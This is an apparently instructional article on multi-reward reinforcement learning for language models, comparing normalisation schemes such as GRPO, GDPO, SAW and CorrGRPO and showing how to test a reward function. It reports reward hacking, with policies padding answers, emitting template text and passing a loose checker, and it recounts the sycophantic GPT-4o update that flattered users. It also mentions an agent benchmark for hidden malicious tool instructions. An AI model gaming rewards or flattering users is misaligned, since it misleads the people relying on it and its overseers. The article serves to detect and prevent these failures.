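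The researchers measured how strongly each reward affected token probabilities. When they added the rewards first and normalised the sum, the effect of self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as strong as that of answer agreement throughout training. When they normalised each reward separately, the two effects were similar in strength. If the rewards were uncorrelated and the standard deviation of self-certainty were 10 times that of answer agreement, answer agreement would contribute about 1% of the sum's variance and have a correlation of about 0.10 with the advantage.

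| Accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | Best | Step 280 |
|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise | 69.4% | 46.5% |
| Normalise separately, then add | 73.0% | 67.2% |

A policy can raise self-certainty by writing predictable text, whether or not it solves the problem. In a run with self-certainty as the only reward, responses shrank to about 100 tokens of template text and accuracy fell to zero by step 200. The run that added the rewards first declined less severely, as one would expect if the agreement reward still had a little influence. Joarder and colleagues ran each version once, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so the exact accuracies are uncertain. The tenfold difference is more reliable because it appeared throughout training.

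### Prompts with different totals

A separate problem arises when the same reward has different scales on different prompts. Suppose the company's rubrics give up to 10 points for a simple question and up to 40 for a long repair. Improving an answer from half the points to three-quarters then adds 2.5 points on the simple question and 10 on the repair, which is four times as much for the same relative improvement.

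GRPO removes this difference between prompts by dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two answers in a group of four earn half the points and the other two earn three-quarters, the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1 under either rubric. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, they are ±1.25 for the simple question and ±5 for the repair, so the repair has four times the influence on training.

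But the division can't rebalance the rewards within a prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns 50% of the rubric's points plus one point for correctness, while a wrong answer earns 55% of the rubric's points.

| Total reward | 10-point rubric | 40-point rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 20 = 21 |
| Wrong answer | 0 + 5.5 = 5.5 | 0 + 22 = 22 |
| Correct answer's advantage under GRPO | +1 | −1 |
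| Correct answer's advantage without the division | +0.25 | −0.5 |

One point for correctness equals 10% of the smaller rubric's maximum but only 2.5% of the larger one's. GRPO therefore reinforces the correct answer to the simple question and the wrong answer to the repair, with equal strength, so the size of the advantages alone doesn't reveal the problem. Dividing every rubric score by the rubric's maximum before adding correctness removes this inconsistency.

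The division also hides differences that a designer may want to keep. In an example from *DIVA-GRPO* (2026), one response in a group earns 0.1 for format, one response in another group earns 0.9 for correctness, and all other responses earn nothing. Both successful responses get an advantage of 1.79, although the designer valued correctness nine times as much as format. Such differences remain without the division. In *GDPO* (2026), for example, rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of ±0.5, while rewards of 0 and 2 give ±1.

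Keeping the differences is risky when a model trains on several kinds of task. In *OneThinker*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one model on tasks ranging from mathematics to locating objects in images. They argue that without the division, tasks with all-or-nothing rewards, such as mathematics, dominate, while tasks with finely graded rewards over a small range lose influence. With the division, easy and hard examples within a task get too much weight relative to those of medium difficulty.

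In *GoLongRL*, Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) had a similar concern about nine types of question on long documents, each with its own metric. An exact-match reward can switch between 0 and 1, whereas a score for a summary's overlap with a reference may barely change from one response to the next. Like Feng and colleagues, they replaced each group's standard deviation with one calculated for the whole task. Together with a second change that gave more weight to hard questions, this raised a small model's average score from 62.2 with ordinary GRPO to 63.0. The gain is modest, so the mismatch between tasks was probably not a major obstacle. Four of the nine types made up more than 90% of the data, and three of those four had all-or-nothing rewards.

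### Reward scale and the KL penalty

The scale of the rewards matters even when their proportions stay the same, because multiplying them all by a number c is equivalent to dividing β by c. If the company changed its judge's scale from 0–10 to 0–100 and kept β the same, the penalty would be ten times weaker relative to the judge's scores.

Rubrics with different point totals have this effect prompt by prompt. An improvement worth 5% of the total adds 0.5 points under the 10-point rubric and 2 points under the 40-point one. With β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(0.5) ≈ 1.6 under the 10-point rubric and by exp(2) ≈ 7.4 under the 40-point one. The policy would therefore move much further from its starting point on repairs, though nobody decided that it should.

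GRPO is different because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels a common factor c. In terms of the raw rewards, its penalty has a strength of roughly β times that standard deviation. This suits the two rubrics, since the one with four times the points also gets four times the penalty. It is a disadvantage when a group's rewards differ only by noise. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the penalty is very weak relative to those rewards, so a β that restrains the policy enough in other groups may let it fit random differences in this one.

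### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

ChatGPT may have had this kind of problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

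OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift.

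Adding rewards could produce this result even if nobody lowers the primary reward's weight. If the algorithm normalises the sum, adding an uncorrelated reward with the same effective weight increases the sum's standard deviation by a factor of √2, which reduces the primary reward's contribution by 29%. If the new reward raises the score for flattery and the primary reward lowers it, their covariance is negative for that behaviour, and the new reward can cancel the primary reward's pressure against it.

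It is impossible to verify whether this happened, because OpenAI published no weights or standard deviations and did not say how it combined the rewards. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. A feedback reward that favours agreeable answers could have caused harm even with a carefully chosen scale.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. Its prepared evaluations of the combined update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Its user trials normally measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so they would have been a poor check on a reward built from the same kind of ratings.

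## Choosing normalisation, weights and conditions

The support company wants correctness to matter most, the rubric score second and format least. When it adds the raw rewards, the order depends on their standard deviations instead. It can avoid this by normalising each reward, as MO-GRPO does, and then adding them with weights that reflect its priorities.

### Five steps in a fixed order

1. Put each reward on a known range, such as 0 to 1.
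2. Within each group of responses to the same prompt, normalise each reward separately:

   z = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

   If every response has the same reward, set z to 0.
3. Multiply each z by the reward's weight.
4. Add the results for each response:

   A = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

5. Normalise these sums over the whole batch:

   final advantage = (A − batch mean of A) / batch standard deviation of A

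Researchers at NVIDIA proposed steps 2 to 5 in *GDPO* in January 2026. The name stands for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization.

A weight applied before step 2 has no effect, because it multiplies the reward and its standard deviation by the same factor. A designer who writes 0.25 × format inside the reward function and then normalises each reward separately gets the same advantages as with 1 × format. Step 2 also cancels the choice of range, but step 1 is still useful because thresholds and conditions need a known range. A known range also makes bugs easy to spot, such as a rubric score of 14 on a scale from 0 to 1.

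Step 5 keeps the size of the updates stable. Without it, every additional reward would enlarge them. For example, the sum of three uncorrelated rewards with weights of 1 has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.73. The NVIDIA researchers found that runs without this step occasionally failed to converge. Step 5 never changes an advantage's sign, because each group's values already sum to zero and the batch mean is therefore zero.

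It does enlarge the advantages when many groups are tied. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, show that with a single reward the factor is

√(number of groups / number of groups whose rewards differ)

If only a quarter of the prompts produce any differences, their advantages double.

### Two responses and two rewards

Suppose a group has two responses and two rewards of 0 or 1, so each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2.

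| Totals | Normalising the sum | Normalising each reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GRPO treats a response that earns both rewards the same as one that earns only one of them, provided the other response earns nothing. Separate normalisation doubles the advantage when both rewards favour the same response. (The table follows the paper in dividing by n − 1 in the standard deviation. Dividing by n gives ±1 and ±2.)

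Both methods prefer the same response, so in this example separate normalisation changes only how much the group counts relative to others in the batch. Dr. GRPO also distinguishes the first two rows. In larger groups, separate normalisation can change which response ranks higher. The NVIDIA researchers found that separate normalisation can produce many more different sets of advantages. Random variation in a judge's scores also produces different advantages, so a higher count isn't always an improvement.

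Another example in the paper doesn't work with equal weights. Three responses earn 1, 1 and 0 for one reward and 0, 0 and 1 for the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. The researchers claim that separate normalisation would give non-zero advantages, but the two sets of normalised values are exact opposites and cancel when added. The company has to decide whether a correct, badly formatted answer is better than a wrong, well-formatted one, and choose weights or conditions that reflect that decision, because normalisation can't determine it.

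### How much separate normalisation helped

The NVIDIA researchers first tested GDPO on tool calling, in which a model must pick the right function and fill in its parameters. One reward, ranging from −3 to 3, measured how well the call matched a reference, and the other was 1 if the format was correct and 0 if not. They trained two Qwen2.5 models for 100 steps with four responses per prompt, and repeated each run five times. The table gives average results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard.

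| Model | Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | Before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Without the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the format. The researchers attribute this to instability, but the difference in scale between the rewards may also have contributed. When the four responses in a group tie on correctness but differ in format, the division makes their advantages about as large as those in groups that differ in correctness. Without it, groups that differ only in format have much less influence on training, because the correctness reward has a range of six points.

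They then trained three reasoning models on mathematics with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The largest differences were on the AIME competition problems.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

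GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO. Neither improved on the original model's accuracy, but both made its answers much shorter. Before training, 71% to 92% of AIME answers exceeded the length limit, compared with at most 6.5% after GDPO and 10.8% after GRPO. For the two larger models, the methods were within one point of each other on the other four tests. With the smallest model, GRPO's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps, while GDPO's kept rising.

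In a programming experiment with DeepSeek-R1-7B, the model trained with GDPO on two rewards passed more tests than the one trained with GRPO, for example 71.2% against 68.1% on Codeforces problems. Adding a third reward, for programs that ran without errors, removed this lead (69.4% against 69.5%), although the GDPO model still produced slightly fewer faulty programs (1.8% against 2.5%).

Other teams have found smaller benefits. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) repeated the tool-calling comparison in *SAW*, using a newer version of the leaderboard. GDPO beat GRPO with the 1.5B model (33.8% against 32.6%) but not with the 3B model (35.6% against 36.3%). Hu and colleagues trained programming models of four sizes with seven rewards. GDPO's average score was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. Separate normalisation therefore doesn't reliably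 raise benchmark scores. Its main benefit is that a reward's scale no longer determines its influence.

### Why halving a weight changed so little

In the mathematics experiment, the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward. The model learned to stay within the length limit in about 100 steps, and its accuracy dropped during that time. To prioritise correctness, the NVIDIA researchers lowered the weight of the length reward for the 7B model. Cutting it from 1 to 0.5 raised the share of AIME answers over the limit only from 2.1% to 2.3% under GRPO and from 0.2% to 0.8% under GDPO. The share rose clearly only when the weight was 0.25.

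The length reward's weight has no effect once every response in a group meets the limit, because the reward's normalised value is then zero. A lower weight may slow the policy's progress towards that point without changing where it ends up. A lower weight also doesn't stop training from favouring shorter answers on problems the policy never solves, where length alone decides which response is reinforced. GRPO cancels the weight on these problems, as it cancelled the small bonus per word. GDPO keeps the weight, but the update still favours shorter answers.

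### Paying one reward only when another is earned

A conditioned reward changes this. The policy receives it only if a more important reward has reached a threshold:

conditioned reward = easy reward if important reward ≥ threshold, otherwise 0

For the mathematics task, a response gets the length reward only if its answer is correct. If all the answers are wrong, all the responses get 0 for both rewards, so the policy no longer learns to give up sooner on hard problems. This condition also separates responses that used to tie. The table shows a group of four after step 4, with both weights at 1.

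| Answer | Length reward for any answer | Length reward for correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | +2.00 | +2.73 |
| Correct but long | 0 | +0.42 |
| Wrong but short | 0 | −1.58 |
| Wrong and long | −2.00 | −1.58 |

Only correct answers can earn the conditioned length reward, so it effectively raises the weight of correctness as well as changing the rule for length.

The next table gives the 7B model's accuracy on AIME for each weight, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets. Before training, accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of answers were over 4,000 tokens.

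| Length weight | GRPO, any answer | GDPO, any answer | GRPO, correct only | GDPO, correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

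With the conditioned reward, each reduction in the weight led to more long answers, as a designer would expect, though under GDPO almost all of the increase came as the weight fell from 1 to 0.75. At a weight of 1, GDPO with the condition was more accurate than the original model and kept 88% of answers within the limit. But it exceeded the limit far more often than GDPO without the condition, so conditioning is a poor choice when the limit is strict. AIME has only 30 problems, so a difference of a point or two in accuracy could easily be chance.

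The formula also works only if 0 is the worst value of the easy reward. Suppose the easy reward is a length penalty of −1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. If the condition sets the penalty to 0 for every wrong answer, a wrong answer gets a better length score than a correct long one. Shifting penalties to a range of 0 to 1 before adding conditions prevents this.

### Rare failures and tiny differences become large

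Normalising rewards separately gives each one the same spread in every group where it varies at all. This is a problem when the differences are unimportant.

If one response in a group of n fails a check and the rest pass, the normalised values are

failure: −√(n − 1)

each pass: +1 / √(n − 1)

Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and the only answer without numbered steps is one of the correct ones. After each reward is normalised, correctness contributes +1 or −1, and format contributes −2.65 for the answer without numbered steps and 0.38 for each of the others. With equal weights, the correct answer without numbered steps gets 1 − 2.65 = −1.65, while a wrong answer with them gets −1 + 0.38 = −0.62, so training discourages the correct answer more strongly. Adding the raw rewards would have given both a total of 1. The correct answer scores higher only if the format weight is less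 than about 0.66 times the correctness weight.

Such groups may be uncommon. If 99% of responses pass the format check, only 8% of groups of eight contain a failure, and the format reward has no effect in the others. It has little influence across the batch, even though it can reverse the ranking in the few groups where it varies.

Noise in a judge's scores affects many more groups. Suppose two correct answers get a rubric score of 0.70 and two wrong ones get 0.71. Adding the raw rewards gives totals of 1.70 and 0.71, which normalise to advantages of +1 for the correct answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If each reward is normalised separately, the rubric contributes −1 for the correct answers and +1 for the wrong ones. With equal weights, the 0.01 difference in rubric scores then cancels the advantage from correctness. He and colleagues give a similar example in which random differences of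 ±0.05 become ±1.41 and reverse the order of two responses.

The tiny constant that software adds to the standard deviation doesn't prevent this. The TRL code on *GDPO*'s project page adds 0.0001 when it normalises summed rewards. A constant of that size would reduce the rubric's contribution in this example by only 2%. A designer can set a higher floor:

z = (reward − group mean) / max(group standard deviation, floor)

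A floor of 0.05 would shrink the contributions from ±1 to ±0.1. The company can choose the floor by having the judge score the same answers several times and measuring how much the scores vary. The floor is a precaution with no published tests to support it here, but in their translation experiments Ichihara and colleagues tried dividing by a fixed standard deviation, which also keeps small differences small.

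### Faults that no other quality should offset

A good tone should not make up for a needless factory reset, but it can when the penalty is normalised, because the penalty shrinks as the mistake becomes more common. If only one response in eight makes the mistake, its normalised penalty is 2.65. If seven of the eight make it, each gets a penalty of just 0.38, which a good rubric score can easily outweigh.

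A larger weight helps, but how large it must be depends on how common the fault is and on the other rewards. A hard condition is more dependable. If an answer contains the fault, the company sets all of the answer's rewards to 0 before normalising. As long as no reward can be negative, the answer has the lowest value on every reward, so it can never rank above an answer without the fault.

Giving a reward of 0 to any response with a certain fault requires a reliable check for that fault, because a false alarm removes the reward for a good answer. It also works only if the policy avoids the fault at least occasionally. If every response in a group has it, all the rewards are 0 and the policy learns nothing. In that case, the company should first fine-tune the model on examples without the fault.

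### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights take no account of how much a policy still has to learn about each reward. He and colleagues noticed in a tool-calling run that the correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward was still near zero when correctness was rising. Their method, stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), recalculates the weights for each batch from the coefficient of variation:

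coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

weight = this reward's coefficient / sum of all the coefficients

For a reward of 0 or 1, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p) / p), where p is the share of responses that earn the reward. A format reward that 99% of responses earn has a coefficient of 0.1, and a correctness reward that half of them earn has a coefficient of 1. Weights proportional to these coefficients would be 9% for format and 91% for correctness. The method also reduces the weight of a judge whose scores hardly vary.

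Adding a constant to a reward changes its coefficient of variation. A judge's scores with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1 have a coefficient of 0.14. Adding 10 to each score would lower it to 0.06 without changing the differences between answers. He and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that they tested only two rewards at a time.

In tool-calling runs, adding SAW to GDPO raised accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% with the 1.5B model and from 35.6% to 36.6% with the 3B model. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the score from 18.80 to 19.07 out of 20. The same judge provided both the training rewards and the test scores for the summaries, so this gain may partly reflect its preferences. SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step.

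Wang and colleagues reduce a reward's weight as its average approaches the maximum:

adjusted weight = weight × (1 − s)^γ

Here s is the batch average as a fraction of the reward's range, and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. With γ = 0, the method is GDPO. The adjustment can change the sign of an advantage. Suppose a response has +2 for format and −1 for correctness, and the policy earns 90% of the possible format reward but only 50% of the correctness reward. With equal initial weights, the response's sum is +1 when γ = 0 but 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3 when γ = 1. It changes sign at γ ≈ 0.43.

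Wang and colleagues compared several methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with rewards for correctness and for short answers. The average covers four mathematics tests.

| Method | AIME 2024 | Average accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GDPO | 22.2% | 42.6% | 487 |
| SAW | 25.6% | 47.4% | 855 |
| Saturation-aware reweighting, γ = 0.75 | 28.3% | 49.9% | 856 |

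Saturation-aware reweighting did best on average, but its lead over SAW is uncertain because one method had two training runs and the other had three, with standard deviations of about two points. All three methods reduced the model's accuracy on AIME by nearly half or more. Incorrect answers could also earn the length reward. The comparison doesn't include a length reward given only for correct answers, which might have prevented much of this loss without changing the weights.

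The researchers also set a random share of the length rewards to 0, to simulate a faulty check. With 10% set to 0, accuracy hardly changed. With 30%, GDPO lost 5.9 points, SAW lost 2.3 and saturation-aware reweighting lost 2.1 or 2.7, depending on γ. Normal training had gained 10 to 12 points. Each result with corrupted rewards comes from a single run.

Saturation-aware reweighting is dangerous for safety rewards. If 99% of answers avoid false claims, a γ of 0.75 multiplies that reward's weight by 0.03, so the remaining 1% has almost no effect on training. Wang and colleagues note that their method does not protect a reward the policy has already learned to earn. In their runs, higher values of γ improved correctness but lowered the length reward.

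CorrGRPO, Hu and colleagues' method with a divisor based on correlations, uses this formula:

advantage = (total reward − group mean) / √(sum of all correlations between rewards)

The sum includes each reward's correlation with itself, which is 1. Two uncorrelated rewards give a divisor of √2, and two perfectly correlated ones give a divisor of 2. The method therefore makes smaller updates when rewards are positively correlated. With a single reward, the divisor is 1 and the formula becomes Dr. GRPO's.

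| Test | GRPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, 7B model, average of four tests | 47.3% | 51.5% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-7B, average of two tests | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| AgentDojo, 3B model, tasks completed and attacks resisted | 60.1% | 89.6% |
| AgentDojo, 8B model, same measure | 80.3% | 79.6% |

AgentDojo tests whether an agent can finish a user's task while ignoring malicious instructions hidden in its tools' output. The gains are larger than those from SAW. But Hu and colleagues' main results don't include Dr. GRPO, so some of the improvement may come from no longer dividing by the standard deviation, rather than from accounting for correlations. CorrGRPO would also leave the judge's scores dominant in the support company's reward.

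The company should start with fixed weights and conditions, which are easier to understand and adjust. Changing weights automatically makes sense only if its logs show that a reward the policy has nearly maximised still interferes with the others.

### Settings in TRL and verl

In Hugging Face's TRL, a designer can pass several reward functions to the GRPO trainer and set their weights with *reward_weights*. The weights are equal by default. The manual describes the logged reward as a weighted sum, so a designer who sets only these weights should not assume that each reward is normalised separately.

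The setting *scale_rewards* controls the division:

| Value | Effect |
|---|---|
| "group" (default) | Divides by the group's standard deviation |
| "batch" | Subtracts the group's mean but divides by the batch's standard deviation |
| False | Subtracts the mean and does not divide |

None of these values rebalances rewards that the trainer has already added together. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* recommends combining "batch" with a loss that averages over all tokens to reproduce a study that found "batch" more effective than GRPO's usual scaling. The index's recipe for Dr. GRPO changes the loss but doesn't set *scale_rewards* to False, so a team that wants both of Dr. GRPO's changes should set that value explicitly.

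TRL also logs each reward's mean and standard deviation, and the share of samples in groups where every sample has the same reward. Hugging Face says the standard deviation of the summed reward is calculated over the full batch. A team that needs the spread within each group should calculate it from saved rewards.

NVIDIA lists implementations of GDPO for the open-source training libraries TRL and verl, and for its own NeMo-RL. The code on the project page is a modified copy of TRL 0.18.0, while the mathematics and programming experiments used verl. Because these libraries change quickly, a team should check what its installed version does. It can give the trainer a small group of responses with two made-up rewards, then multiply one of the rewards by 10 and see whether the advantages change. If they do, the trainer isn't normalising the rewards separately.

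### The support company's new reward

The company keeps its three rewards and adds a safety check, which returns 0 if an answer tells the customer to erase their settings without need and 1 otherwise. The check has to allow a factory reset when the support record lists it as the solution. Before normalising, the company applies its conditions:

correctness′ = safe × correctness

quality′ = safe × rubric score (0 to 1)

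format′ = safe × correctness × format

It then normalises each of these within the group, with a floor on the standard deviation of the rubric score, and adds them:

A = 1 × z(correctness′) + 0.5 × z(quality′) + 0.1 × z(format′)

Finally, it normalises A over the batch.

The quality weight is set to 0.5 so that quality cannot outweigh correctness. In a group of n responses, two normalised quality scores can differ by at most √(2n), while the normalised correctness scores of a correct and a wrong answer differ by at least 2. A correct answer therefore never ranks below a wrong one if the quality weight is at most √(2/n) times the correctness weight. This ratio is 0.5 for groups of eight and 0.35 for groups of 16. The format reward cannot change this order because wrong answers never earn it.

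Here are the old and new advantages for four answers to the router question. The old advantages come from adding correctness, format and the rubric score in points, then normalising the sum. The new advantages are the values of A before the batch step.

| Answer | Correctness | Rubric | Format | Old advantage | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete but curt | 1 | 0.83 | 1 | +0.39 | +1.58 |
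| Friendly, but omits saving and has no numbered steps | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | −1.17 | +1.10 |
| Polished, but names the wrong setting | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | −0.65 | −0.77 |
| Complete and polite, but begins with a factory reset | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | +1.43 | −1.91 |

The old reward reinforced the factory reset most strongly and ranked the incomplete answer below the wrong one. The new reward corrects both mistakes. However, the unsafe answer's quality score of 0 accounts for most of the spread in this group, so the rubric separates the other three answers less clearly. If unsafe answers are common, the company could calculate the rubric's mean and standard deviation from the safe answers only and give unsafe answers a fixed low value.

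Questions without a confirmed solution need a different rule. They have no correctness score, so no answer to them could meet the condition for the format reward. For these questions, the company should drop correctness from the formula, keep the safety condition and give the format reward only when the rubric score reaches a minimum.

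## Testing a reward function before and during training

The support company could have found most of the faults in its draft reward before training anything. That draft was

reward = correctness (0 or 1) + judge's overall score (1 to 10) + format (0 or 1) + 0.01 × number of words

The tests below use this draft. All the figures for the company are invented, though they are consistent with one another.

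### Scoring answers that should lose

Someone at the company writes a good answer to the router question and several bad ones of the kinds a model might learn to produce, then scores them all.

| Response | Words | Correctness | Judge | Format | Length bonus | Total | Total without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete answer | 120 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 10 |
| Short but complete | 40 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 0.4 | 9.4 | 9 |
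| Complete answer plus 400 words of filler | 520 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 10 |
| Complete answer pasted five times | 600 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6.0 | 13.0 | 7 |
| Confident explanation of the wrong setting | 250 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| Numbered list of every setting on the router | 60 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 |

Three bad responses score above the complete answer. Deleting the length bonus moves the repeated answer below the complete one, but the padded answer and the wrong answer now tie with it. The judge doesn't deduct points for filler, and it scores the wrong answer high enough to make up for the missing correctness point.

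The correctness check has a fault that doesn't show in the totals, because the list of settings still ranks low. The program searches for the name of the right setting anywhere in the response, so a list of every setting passes. The company should therefore read each column as well as the total.

Checks on mathematical answers can have the same fault. In a small experiment on grade-school problems, a researcher compared three answer-checking programs with an LLM judge on 500 answers. The first program accepted an answer if the correct number appeared anywhere in it, and 57 of the 192 answers it accepted were wrong. The second checked only the last number, and 5 of the 133 answers it accepted were wrong. The third required the number to be inside special tags. It accepted only 2 wrong answers but rejected 96 of the 140 correct ones, mostly because the model had left out the tags.

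*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends adding near misses to such a test, because a bug in the reward and a failure to learn can look the same on a training curve. For the router question, a near miss could be an answer that leaves out the step of saving the setting. The company should keep all the test answers and rescore them whenever it changes the reward, the judge or the judge's instructions.

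### Checking each term's sign and range

The company next changes one property of an answer at a time and checks which reward terms change. Adding 100 words of filler to the complete answer raises its total reward by 1, the same amount it gets for the correct fix. This test would also have caught the sign error in Hugging Face's old example, where a completion of exactly the target length scored 0 and one of 1,000 characters scored 980.

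The range of each term matters too. If the software allows 1,500 words, the length bonus can reach 15, while the other three terms together can't exceed 12. The company should also check what the function returns when something breaks. If it records a judge's score of 0 whenever the judge's server fails to respond, the complete answer's reward drops from 11.2 to 3.2, and training pushes the policy away from that answer because of a network fault. Repeating the call or leaving the whole group out of the update would be safer.

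### Finding out what the reward responds to

The remaining tests before training need real samples from the starting policy. To check for length bias, two employees pick five answers to the router question that they consider equally good.

| Words | 60 | 90 | 120 | 180 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |

The correlation is 0.90, and a straight line fitted to the scores rises by 0.65 points per 100 words. The explicit bonus adds 1 point per 100 words, so removing it would leave about 40% of the reward for length in place. Five answers are weak evidence, so the company should repeat the comparison for many prompts, fitting a separate line for each, and average the slopes.

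It can then calculate how much each term contributes to the total's variance within groups. When terms are correlated, a convenient measure is each term's covariance with the total divided by the total's variance, because these shares add up to 100%. Suppose the judge's score and the length bonus have a correlation of 0.5, and the other terms are uncorrelated.

| Term | Standard deviation within groups | Share of variance |
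|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.2 | 58% |
| Length bonus | 0.8 | 34% |
| Correctness | 0.5 | 8% |
| Format | 0.1 | 0.3% |

The company wanted correctness to matter most, and this table is enough to reject the draft.

Finally, the company samples 64 answers to each prompt and picks the one with the highest reward. Like training, this favors high-reward answers, but it leaves the policy unchanged. If the total reward is roughly normally distributed, the selected answer's total should be about 2.35 standard deviations above the mean, which gives these averages.

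| Measure | All samples | Highest reward of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 80% |
| Judge's score | 6.5 | 9.0 |
| Correct format | 99% | 100% |
| Words | 130 | 275 |
| Total reward | 9.3 | 13.6 |

Correctness improves, but not enough to approve the reward. The highest-scoring answer is wrong for a fifth of the prompts, even though almost every group of 64 contains dozens of correct answers. The highest-scoring answers are also twice as long as the average answer. Someone should read at least 50 of them, starting with the wrong ones, to see what the judge scored highly.

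Lamparth and colleagues recommend this kind of selection because scores on a fixed set of responses can't show whether a correction has moved a bias elsewhere. It is still a mild test, because picking the best of 64 responses moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of at most ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 per response, and a long training run can move it much further.

### What to record during training

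If the company trained on the draft anyway, its log might look like this.

| Measure | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | 9.3 | 11.6 | 15.1 | 20.9 |
| Correctness | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Judge's score | 6.5 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 7.9 |
| Format | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Words | 130 | 240 | 520 | 1,150 |
| Repeated five-word sequences | 2% | 3% | 11% | 38% |
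| KL divergence per response | 0 | 6 | 19 | 55 |
| Groups tied on correctness | 1% | 12% | 24% | 35% |
| Held-out judge prefers new answer | – | 58% | 49% | 31% |

A plot of the total reward alone would show steady progress, although 88% of the gain comes from the length bonus. The held-out judge, a model from another family whose scores are not used in the reward, scores the answers highest at step 100, while the training judge's scores keep rising until at least step 200. The company should return to the checkpoint from step 100 and correct the reward before continuing.

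Counting ties only on total reward would hide the growing number of groups in which correctness has no influence. Answers almost always differ in length, so under the draft reward function hardly any group would tie on the total, even when all its answers score the same on correctness. Ties should therefore be counted for each term as well as for the total.

The held-out judge may also favor longer answers. To control for this, the company can compare only pairs in which the new and original answers differ in length by less than 10%. If the judge prefers the new answers in 58% of all pairs at step 100 but in only 54% of these pairs, part of the apparent improvement came from length. By step 300 there may be no such pairs left, and then someone has to read the answers. A company with a rubric can also track the self-internalization gap, which doesn't require a second judge.

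Verma suggests saving every sampled response, or a subset if there are too many, along with its separate rewards and the version of the reward code. The company could then rescore old responses after fixing a bug, or search them for a trick it discovers later.

### One run, two verdicts

In the experiment on grade-school problems, the researcher then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, with each of the three answer checks as its reward. How successful a run looked depended on how the researcher measured it.

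| Reward used in training | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number inside tags | Number inside tags | 10.0% | 27.0% |
| Number inside tags | Last number | 26.5% | 28.2% |
| Last number | Last number | 26.5% | 32.5% |
| Last number | LLM judge, most probable tokens | 46.0% | 32.0% |

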